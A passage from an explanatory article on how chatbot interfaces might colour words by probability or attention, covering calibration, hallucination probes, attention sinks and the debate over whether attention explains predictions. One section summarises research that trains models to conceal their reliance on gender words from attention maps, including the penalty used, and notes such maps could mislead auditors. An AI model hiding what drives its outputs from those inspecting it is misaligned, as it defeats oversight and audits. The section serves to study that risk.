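| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

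All six became more accurate and worse calibrated. The additional training caused most of the loss in calibration, and the chat format added a little. Asking the assistants how confident they were did not solve the problem. Depending on how the researchers asked, the assistants' average stated confidence in an answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

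The pattern also holds when models answer in their own words, which is closer to what a colour display would show. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the average probability of the tokens in an answer as its confidence. On trivia questions, the calibration error of three assistant models was between 0.17 and 0.34. It fell to between 0.03 and 0.11 when the matching base models scored the same answers. A display could use this method to colour the assistant's answer with the base model's probabilities. But on a harder set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the error was still 0.23 to 0.32 with the base models.

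The type of later training seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. They asked each question 50 times and treated the share of answers that agreed as the model's confidence. The base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Across more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step about school mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a modest share of the 50. So the same shade can mean different things for the same model, depending on how it was asked to answer.

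These comparisons need a base model, so outsiders can make them only if the developer has released one. Good calibration alone would not make the colours useful. If a model answered 70% of questions correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 0.70, it would be perfectly calibrated, but every answer would have the same colour.

### Signals that come closer to truth

Researchers have tried to remove the uncertainty that has nothing to do with facts. Fadeeva and colleagues proposed claim-conditioned probability in 2024. For each word, their method takes the ten likeliest alternatives, puts each into the sentence, and uses a second model to judge whether the new version has the same meaning, contradicts the original or makes a different kind of statement. It then computes

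claim-conditioned probability = probability of all words with the same meaning ÷ probability of all words with the same or a contradictory meaning

Claim-conditioned probability would help with the low probability that GPT-2 small gave to "Paris" as the capital of France. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.06, "Lyon" has 0.01, and the other 0.93 is spread over words such as "not" and "a", which begin a different kind of statement. Colouring by ordinary probability would make "Paris" very dark. Its claim-conditioned probability is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.01), or 0.86, which would make it fairly pale. The method would not help with the confident mistake. If "Sydney" has 0.95 and "Canberra" has 0.05, the claim-conditioned probability of "Sydney" is still 0.95.

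The method scores a whole claim by multiplying the values of its words. Fadeeva and colleagues tested it on biographies of famous people, using models that are now old. In English its AUC was between 0.58 and 0.71, an improvement on the 0.54 to 0.64 for ordinary probability but far too low for reliable fact-checking.

Later tests on newer models gave similar results. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of about 20,700 claims in four languages, found "substantial room for improvement" in the existing methods. Dentan and colleagues compared several of them on 16 models. Claim-conditioned probability was the best overall, but when it flagged just enough of the most uncertain claims to catch a fifth of the false ones, only 69% of the flagged claims were false on average. Their own method, which judges whether two words contradict each other by how often they have the same neighbours in Wikipedia, reached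 78% and needs much less computing power. With either method, a display that flagged only these claims would leave four-fifths of the false ones unmarked.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers by meaning. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" all count as one answer. If seven out of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. A measure called semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to these groups. It takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer many times. As Tan and colleagues note, it also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. It is hard to turn into word colours, because long answers to one question may cover quite different things. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a version adapted to such text had an AUC of 0.71, no better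 than simple entropy.

Obeso and colleagues got better results with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers at each token to estimate whether that token belongs to an invented detail. To train it, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates, citations and similar details in answers from several models, and label each as supported or not. The probe runs while the model writes, so an interface can highlight suspicious words as they appear.

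On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. That version did equally well on medical questions of a kind it had not seen in training. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine details, it caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 100 details, 10 of them invented, it would highlight about 7 invented details but also 9 genuine ones.

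The labels were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues also warn that many false statements contain no invented detail. "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, wrongly connects a real country and a real city. Their probes may catch some such errors, since they did very well on trivia questions, where a wrong answer is often a real name. Even so, the researchers consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better detection with small neural networks than with the simplest type of probe.

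Unlike probability colours, a probe's highlights show how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during earlier, labelled mistakes. A word can have a high probability and still get a strong warning from the probe.

### Which services provide the numbers

A company that builds an interface on someone else's model can colour words by probability only if the provider returns log probabilities (logprobs). OpenAI's current developer documentation lists them as an optional part of a response. The format includes logprobs for each chosen token and the most likely alternatives.

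Google's support for logprobs is less clear. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that logprobs were available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's platform for business customers. But J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, that these two models don't return logprobs, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Another user reports in the post *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer way of connecting to Gemini has no setting for them.

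Anyone running an open model on their own computers can in principle read every probability, but ELI5 notes that few software libraries return them in a usable form. Comparing repeated answers instead needs only the text, so it works with any chatbot. Claim-conditioned probability needs the alternatives at each position. When Fadeeva and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5, OpenAI returned no more than five, which may have weakened the results. A probe like Obeso and colleagues' needs the model's internal numbers, so only the developer or someone running an open model can add one.

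## How is attention displayed for a selected token?

Attention displays show part of a model's internal computation, usually for one token that the reader selects, whereas probability colours come from the end of that computation.

### The formula and one row of weights

Each attention head computes

softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row of numbers for each token. The head calculates them from the numbers that represent the tokens at that layer, using settings learned during training.

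| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | One query per token, which determines what the head draws on when it processes that token |
| K | One key per token, which the head compares with the queries |
| V | One value per token, the information the head can pass on from it |
| d | How many numbers each query or key contains (64 in GPT-2 small) |
| ᵀ | Turns the table of keys on its side, so that the multiplication compares every query with every key |

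To compare a query with a key, the head multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. It divides this score by √d, where d is how many numbers each contains, so that scores don't grow just because the queries and keys are long. Softmax, which also produces next-token probabilities, then turns the scores into attention weights.

Suppose the model is processing "is" in "The capital of Australia is", and a head with d = 64 gets these made-up results.

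| | The | capital | of | Australia | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of "is" times each key | 24 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Score after dividing by √64 = 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| exp(score) | 20.09 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 7.39 | 1.00 |
| Weight, after dividing by the total of 32.19 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The weights add up to 1 before rounding. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the position of "is".

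The head's full table of weights has five rows, one per token. The row for "The" has a single weight of 1, because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The row for "capital" has two weights, and each later row has one more. Selecting "is" in an attention display shows the last row of this table. The reader doesn't see the other rows, the values or any other head.

### Which row belongs to a word

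A reader who wants to know why the model wrote "Sydney" will naturally click on "Sydney", but in many tools that brings up the wrong row. The model chose "Sydney" using the numbers at the position just before it, "is". *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of this calculation. The model computes the row for "Sydney" one step later, to predict the next token, such as a comma.

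BertViz, a widely known attention tool described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), shows the selected token's own row of attention weights. The interface in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does the same, at least for GPT-type models. It can also colour the text by influence scores, which refer to the current generation step. Someone who switches from the influence colouring to the attention display may therefore be looking first at the production of one word and then at the processing of another.

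A token's own row is the right one for showing how the model processed that token. Vig wanted to know this about pronouns in a prompt, and gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". In one head, "She" gave a high weight to "nurse", while "He" gave more to "doctor".

An interface for lay readers could avoid the problem by showing the previous row when someone selects a word in the model's answer, with a label such as "weights used to write this word". If the tokeniser splits a name into several tokens, the row before the name's first token is usually the most informative, because the later tokens are often almost certain.

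### From lines to coloured text

Vig built BertViz for researchers who study models such as BERT and GPT-2. Its head view lists the text twice, side by side, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it attends to. The colour of a line identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. Selecting a token hides the other tokens' lines and shades the tokens on the right. With the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head directed each word's attention to the word before it, while another spread attention fairly evenly over all the previous words except the first.

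The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, so that researchers can look for unusual patterns. The neuron view shows how the weights for one selected token are calculated from its query and the keys. Vig used it to examine a GPT-2 head whose weights decreased with distance, largely regardless of the content of the text, and traced most of this effect to a few of the 64 numbers in each query and key.

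Lines become hard to follow in a long text. Li and colleagues instead use a one-dimensional heatmap, ordinary wrapped text with a coloured background behind each token. The user picks a head from a grid that shows how important each one is for the output, then clicks on a token. This design is the closest to what a lay reader might see in a chatbot. Li and colleagues intended it to be easy to navigate without deep knowledge of the model. But their three case studies deal with research problems in summarisation, translation and question answering, and they did not test the interface on lay readers.

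All these displays leave out most of the weights. Domyn Edge, a small open model from October 2026 with 3.9 billion parameters, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Its total of 1,152 heads is eight times that of GPT-2 small. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open model from 2024, has 16,128 heads. For a text of 200 tokens, each head computes 20,100 weights, or about 23 million across all the heads in Domyn Edge. A reader who selects the last token in one head sees 200 of them.

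### Attention sinks

In the worked example, "The" gets by far the highest weight, although it doesn't indicate which country the question is about. This is common in real models. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that gets high attention weight regardless of its meaning, and it is usually the first token. Vig noticed in an earlier paper on BertViz, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), that many GPT-2 heads put all their weight on the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often has the highest weight in 98% of heads.

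Barbero and colleagues measured how common strong sinks are in the Llama 3.1 models. The first token received an average weight of at least 0.8 in 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. This token is a special marker placed before the text, so if a tool hides it, the visible words may share only a small part of the weight.

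A common explanation is that the weights must add up to 1. Many heads respond only to particular patterns, and when the pattern is absent, the weight still has to go somewhere. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Gemma 7B, an open Google model. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there. Otherwise, the weight goes to the start marker, whose value is very small, so the head passes on almost nothing.

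Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable for some tasks. The proof uses a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a head put weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, their values would have to be close to zero, and the head could not then output their average at the trigger. A model with one softmax layer can therefore score almost perfectly only by putting nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. With more layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink, using a type of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1.

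The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token never receives information from the others, which makes it a stable place to put surplus attention.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop the model from mixing tokens too much. Each layer blends information from different positions, so after many layers the tokens could become hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. They also found that small models trained on passages of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages formed many, as one would expect if sinks limit mixing.

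These accounts are compatible, but sinks may not always be idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in models that process images. Some had values less than a fifth of the usual size, so heads that used them passed on little. Others had values of normal size and sent the same information to many positions. The two kinds look alike in an attention display because they differ only in their values. The experiments did not cover language models. However, *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, mentions a recent analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output.

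The worked example shows how much the values matter. Suppose the value of "The" has a size of 0.1 and the value of "Australia" has a size of 2. Multiplying these sizes by the tokens' weights gives contributions of 0.06 and 0.46. "Australia" contributes over seven times as much as "The", although an attention display would make "The" much darker.

A designer may want to hide the first token so that the other colours become visible. In the example, the designer then has to rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

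| | The | capital | of | Australia | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| First token hidden | – | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The weight on "Australia" rises from 0.23 to 0.61 although nothing in the model has changed. A reader would think the head concentrates on the country, when it put most of its weight elsewhere. A tool that hides the sink should show how much weight it has removed.

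Removing the first token from the model's input, unlike hiding it in the display, can make the model much worse at predicting text. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model that always had a start marker in first position, then tested it without one. The attention sink disappeared, and the model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

### Combining heads and layers

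Few lay readers would want to search through 1,152 heads, so a tool for them has to choose one or combine several. Suppose three heads in the same layer, including Head A from the worked example, have these weights for "is".

| | The | capital | of | Australia | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Head C | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
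| Average | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The average makes "The" the darkest word, because two of the three heads use it as a sink. The maximum preserves the strong link in head B, but it makes "The" even darker, and the results no longer add up to 1. With a thousand heads, the maximum will make many words dark, since a single head is enough to darken a word. The average can hide a head that matters among hundreds of inactive ones.

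*AttViz*, an online tool by Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020), lets users switch between the average, maximum, minimum and other summaries of each token's attention weight on itself. It therefore can't show which earlier words a selected token drew on.

Some displays use only the last layer, which is closest to the output but may be a poor choice for the Australian example. In Agarwal's experiments on factual prompts, the information had mostly reached the last position before the late layers, so a last-layer display could show little weight on "Australia" even if the answer depended on it. Token labels also become less reliable in later layers. By the last layer, the numbers at "of" also contain information from "The" and "capital".

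Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to account for this mixing. The method averages the heads in each layer, then gives half of each token's weight back to the token itself, because a layer adds to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them. It then multiplies the layers' tables together. Suppose that "is" draws 0.3 from "Australia" in the second layer, and "Australia" drew 0.2 from "capital" in the first. The route from "capital" through "Australia" to "is" counts for 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and rollout adds up all routes from "capital" to "is".

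Rollout has a problem with sinks in models that read from left to right. The first token can draw only on itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of attention in an ordinary model. Rollout would halve this to about 23% per layer. If every token gave the first one that share in every layer, 93% of the total weight would end up there after ten layers. Rollout also ignores the values and the feed-forward layers.

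### Attention between sentences

*A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAVIS, a tool that combines attention weights by sentence. Each dot in its display stands for a pair of sentences, and pointing at a dot shows both sentences and their score. The score is the highest weight between any token in one sentence and any token in the other, across all layers and heads. For two sentences of 20 tokens each in a model with 1,152 heads, the score is the largest of 460,800 weights.

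This mostly avoids the wrong-row problem, because the model produced every token in a sentence, except the first, from a position in that same sentence. Sinks are harder to avoid because the first sentence of a text contains the first token. Unless a tool excludes that token, nearly every later sentence will appear strongly linked to the first. *Which Sentence Receives the Most Attention?*, a George Washington University blog post, reports that the first sentence does.

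Seo and colleagues first tried SAVIS with public-relations practitioners who were not specialists in language models. The practitioners used Gemma 7B to rate public comments on a US environmental law and customer reviews on Amazon. The model rated each text 0 or 1 on four aspects of the writer's relationship with the organisation, such as trust. It gave one comment that strongly supported the law a 0 for trust. SAVIS showed a score of only 0.06 between the comment's supportive opening and the final rating. The practitioners changed the prompt so that the model reasoned step by step, and average accuracy on the environmental comments rose from 77.5% to 94%. Step-by-step reasoning often improves answers anyway, so the gain does not prove that the low score reflected the cause of the error.

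In a separate comparison, 20 participants looked for errors in the ratings and revised the prompts. They had 60 minutes for each set of texts and used SAVIS, BertViz, both together, another attention tool called Dodrio, or no visualisation. Each cell gives the average for the environmental comments, then for the Amazon reviews.

| Tool | Errors found | Minutes per error | Prompt revisions | Final accuracy |
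|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 88.5% / 85.0% |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 86.3% / 83.7% |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 91.8% / 87.7% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 2.5 / 3.4 | 87.8% / 84.5% |
| No visualisation | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 83.1% / 83.1% |

Without visualisation, accuracy was 77.5% for the comments and 82.5% for the reviews. Every tool improved on this, and combining sentence and token views gave the highest accuracy. SAVIS led Dodrio by only about three of the 400 ratings for the comments and four or five of the 920 for the reviews. Its lead over no visualisation was about 21 ratings for the comments and 17 for the reviews.

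Seo and colleagues do not report the participants' backgrounds, so the comparison cannot show how lay readers would do. They also do not report how they assigned people to tools or how much the results varied between people. They did not test false or random links between sentences, so they cannot rule out that the display helped by leading participants to compare sentences carefully, whether or not the attention scores were informative.

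### Getting hold of the weights

Attention weights exist only inside a running model. Services for closed models return text and sometimes log probabilities, so an outside company can't build an attention display for them unless the provider releases the weights. The company could run the same text through an open model and colour it with that model's attention. The colours would show how the open model processed the text, which may be quite different from how the closed model produced it.

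Open models also have a practical obstacle, which is the number of attention weights. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one head has about 5 billion, so fast attention code such as FlashAttention works through the text in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. A display has to use slower code, or recalculate the row it needs from the selected token's query and the stored keys. Recalculating a single row takes little compute, which suits an interface where the reader selects one token at a time.

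Changes in the models themselves are harder to work around. Many recent open models in Raschka's gallery use gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 after the head has applied its weights. A gate close to 0 can switch a head off without a sink. Qiu and colleagues found that gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. This makes the display look cleaner, but it can still mislead. One head might give "Australia" a weight of 0.90 with a gate of 0.01, while another gives it a weight of 0.20 with a gate of 1. If their values are similar, the second head passes on far more about Australia, but the display would shade the word much darker for the first.

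OpenAI's open model gpt-oss also has a sink, but *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025), a blog post, describes it as a learned score that does not belong to any token. If this sink had the score of 3 in the worked example and "The" had 0 instead, the weights on the five visible words would add up to only 0.39. A tool that rescaled them to add up to 1 would hide the weight that went to the sink.

With sparse attention, a layer uses only some of the earlier tokens. Several large models from autumn 2026 select at most 2,048 at a time, about 0.2% of a full context of a million tokens. A separate component makes the selection, so an uncoloured word may be one that the head could not use. Other layers have a sliding window and can use only recent text. In Domyn Edge, 24 of the 36 layers are limited to the last 1,024 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that also compresses groups of neighbouring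 tokens into single entries before selecting among them. Each weight then applies to a whole group, so colouring one word in it would be falsely precise. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that 38 of the 40 layers in the model's successor use a version of this method.

Linear attention removes the row of weights. As Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, it compresses the earlier text into a running summary, from which the model cannot retrieve individual tokens directly. Most models that use it keep some ordinary or sparse layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest Qwen3.5 model has 15 full attention layers out of 60, all of them gated. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, has 69 linear layers and 24 gated sparse ones, as Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable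 Open-Weight Models This Week*. An attention display for either model would cover only about a quarter of its layers.

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct implied attention weights for layers that have none. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) did this for Mamba, a type of model that also carries earlier text in a running summary. The reconstructed weights also concentrated on the first token, especially in the last layers, although Ran-Milo had cited Mamba-based models as an example of models without sinks.

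## Does an attention display show why the model chose a word?

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.30, and a random draw lands on "Sydney". The attention weights for this step would have been the same if the draw had landed on "Canberra", because the model computes them before the software picks a token. An attention display therefore can't show why "Sydney" appeared instead of "Canberra". At best, it can help explain why both names were probable, though researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions.

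### Different weights, same answer

The debate began with models that are tiny by current standards. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. In their main model, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. A single attention layer then combines these lists into one, which the model uses to make its decision. They reasoned that if attention weights explained the decision, words with high weights should also score high on other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different decision.

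To test the first prediction, they compared the attention weights with two kinds of influence score, one from gradients and one from deleting each word in turn. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, attention's average agreement was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For posts about baseball and hockey, none of the averages exceeded 0.14. The two influence scores usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. But in a simpler model, which did not mix information between words before the attention layer, attention's agreement with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

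To test the second prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and kept the rest of the model unchanged. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had started with a very high weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the classifiers' output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", yet the model still gave the review a score of 0.01. One exception was the task of spotting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change the positive predictions.

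Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the importance of the attention layer's own inputs. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. In models with attention over sentences, they set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed. It changed in only 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5% when they removed a random sentence instead. The weights therefore gave some indication of importance, but the decision usually did not depend on the sentence with the highest weight. This is partly because a text can be redundant. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, and the model can do without any one of them.

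In another test, researchers removed items one by one from the top of a ranking until the model's decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients beat ranking by attention weights on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on. In models without this mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients, or better.

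### The case for the defence

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the evidence that attention agrees only weakly with influence scores convincing, but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parts of the model that compute them, then searched for new weights separately for each text. This did not show that any single model would produce all the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation among several, so finding another would not necessarily make it false.

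"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. The first forces all the attention weights to be equal and measures the change in F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention and the dataset could not settle whether attention explains a model's output. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test trains the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these models, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. It also gives readers less reason to treat any one attention map as the explanation.

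For the third test, they took the weights from a trained attention model and gave them to a much simpler model that processes each word separately. Useful weights should help the simpler model too. For the fourth, they trained a complete new model to copy the original's predictions with weights as different as possible from the original's. Such models existed, but their weights were usually less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. The table shows the simple model's F1 with weights from each source.

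| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original model made its decision because of those words. A doctor's list of useful words might also help the simple model without explaining how any other model works.

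Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They accept that the alternative models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. According to later work reviewed in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the usefulness of attention as an explanation also depends heavily on the task.

### A model trained to hide its use of gender

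Someone could also manipulate an attention map deliberately. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. In one task, the model read a short biography and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "Ms." and "he" became useful clues. They then added a penalty during training:

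penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention weight on the gender words)

The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that puts half its attention on gender words and 0.01 for one that puts 1% there.

The method was tested on several models. In BERT, average attention to gender words fell from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Without the gender words, BERT's accuracy was 95.0%.

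That gap is small, but another task gives clearer evidence. The researchers joined a sentence from a film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, asked for the sentiment of the review, and penalised attention to the review. A model that ignored the review would be right about half the time by guessing. BERT was still about 90% accurate, although even the head that attended most to the review gave it only about 0.001% of its attention.

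The models got around the penalty in different ways. The simplest model made the numbers that represent gender words larger, which offset their low attention weights. A recurrent model passed information from those words to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set this model's attention weights for pronouns to zero in a task that depended on them, it still got more than 99% of cases right.

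Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the maps deceived people. They showed biographies, predictions and highlighted words to three graduate students proficient in English and unfamiliar with the research. Each student judged 50 examples from each of three recurrent models, all of which used gender and were about 96% accurate. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention maps, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The manipulated maps averaged 2.67, close to the 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Maps from a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the role of gender but scored only 1.00, because they often put all the weight on one uninformative word.

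The three graduate students' judgments were almost unanimous, but they cannot show how often such maps would mislead lay readers. The models also needed special training to produce these maps, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary chatbots produce them. The finding matters most for audits, because a company that wanted to conceal a model's use of gender could show a regulator an attention map with no sign of it, and the map would still accurately display the model's attention weights.

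### What carries over to current models

The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to a modern chatbot. Most of the classifiers had a single attention layer and chose between two and ten categories, whereas a language model has hundreds or thousands of heads and chooses from tens of thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith warn that their test would be too crude for language models, because almost any removal might change the next word. Researchers can still verify that some attention heads affect a language model's output. In GPT-2 small, for example, suppressing either of two heads that attend to a country's name lowers the score of the right capital. But for several reasons, a token's attention weight may not reflect its effect on the output.

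One is the size of the values, which is why "Australia" could contribute more than "The" in the earlier example despite its lower weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these contributions in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Punctuation marks and the special markers that separate passages had large weights but generally made small contributions. Separators with higher weights tended to have smaller values (a correlation of −0.69). Common words also had smaller values than rare ones, but their weights were almost the same. A map of raw weights therefore exaggerates the role of words such as "the".

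Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model on sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. In the best layer, matching words by weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and matching them by contribution gave 25.0%. The meaning of a row of weights also depended on the layer. When the model had just written "a" and was about to write "student", heads in the early layers attended to "ein" ("a"), while heads in the later layers attended to "Schüler" ("student").

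Even a display that corrects for value sizes does not show whether a token raised or lowered a word's score. If one token's contribution raised the score of "Sydney" and an equally large contribution from another token lowered it, the display would give both tokens the same shade.

Attention weights are also hard to tie to single words because the model mixes information between positions. In the old classifiers, the recurrent network did this, and Pruthi and colleagues' pronoun test shows how thoroughly it could. In a language model, the earlier attention layers do it, so a high weight on "of" in a later layer need not mean that the model used the word "of". Attention maps also leave out what the feed-forward layers compute.

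In practice, an attention map may reveal little about why a model chose a word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions that tell a language model not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. A reader could not tell from these averages whether the model had obeyed. The averages cover all heads, so a few heads might still have differed.

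Results also vary between models and tasks. *ICE* (2026) ran deletion tests on seven open models and found that, for film reviews, attention came out ahead from 44% of the time for GPT-2 to 95% for Qwen 2.5-7B. Its guidelines recommend attention for short texts about sentiment but rate attention and gradients as equally good for long texts. For sorting texts by topic, they recommend attention for most models and gradients for Mistral 7B. A lay reader cannot tell which of these cases applies to the chatbot they are using.

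*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention maps as useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by changing the model. If a head links "She" to "nurse", for instance, a researcher can switch off that head and see whether the output changes, but most people reading a chatbot's answer cannot.

### Influence scores

Influence scores measure the effect of the input more directly than attention does. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when such scores already exist.

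The simplest method removes a piece of text and measures how far the log probability of the output falls:

influence = logprob with the full prompt − logprob without the piece

If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.30 with the full prompt and 0.02 without "Australia", the influence of "Australia" is ln 0.30 − ln 0.02 = 2.71. A negative score means the piece of the prompt made the output less likely. Each score is calculated for a particular output, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" can have different maps, which attention weights alone can't provide.

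Removing one piece at a time fails when the prompt contains the same clue twice. An example is the prompt "I grew up in Australia. The capital of Australia is", with these made-up results.

| Text removed | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| First "Australia" | 0.29 |
| Second "Australia" | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.02 |

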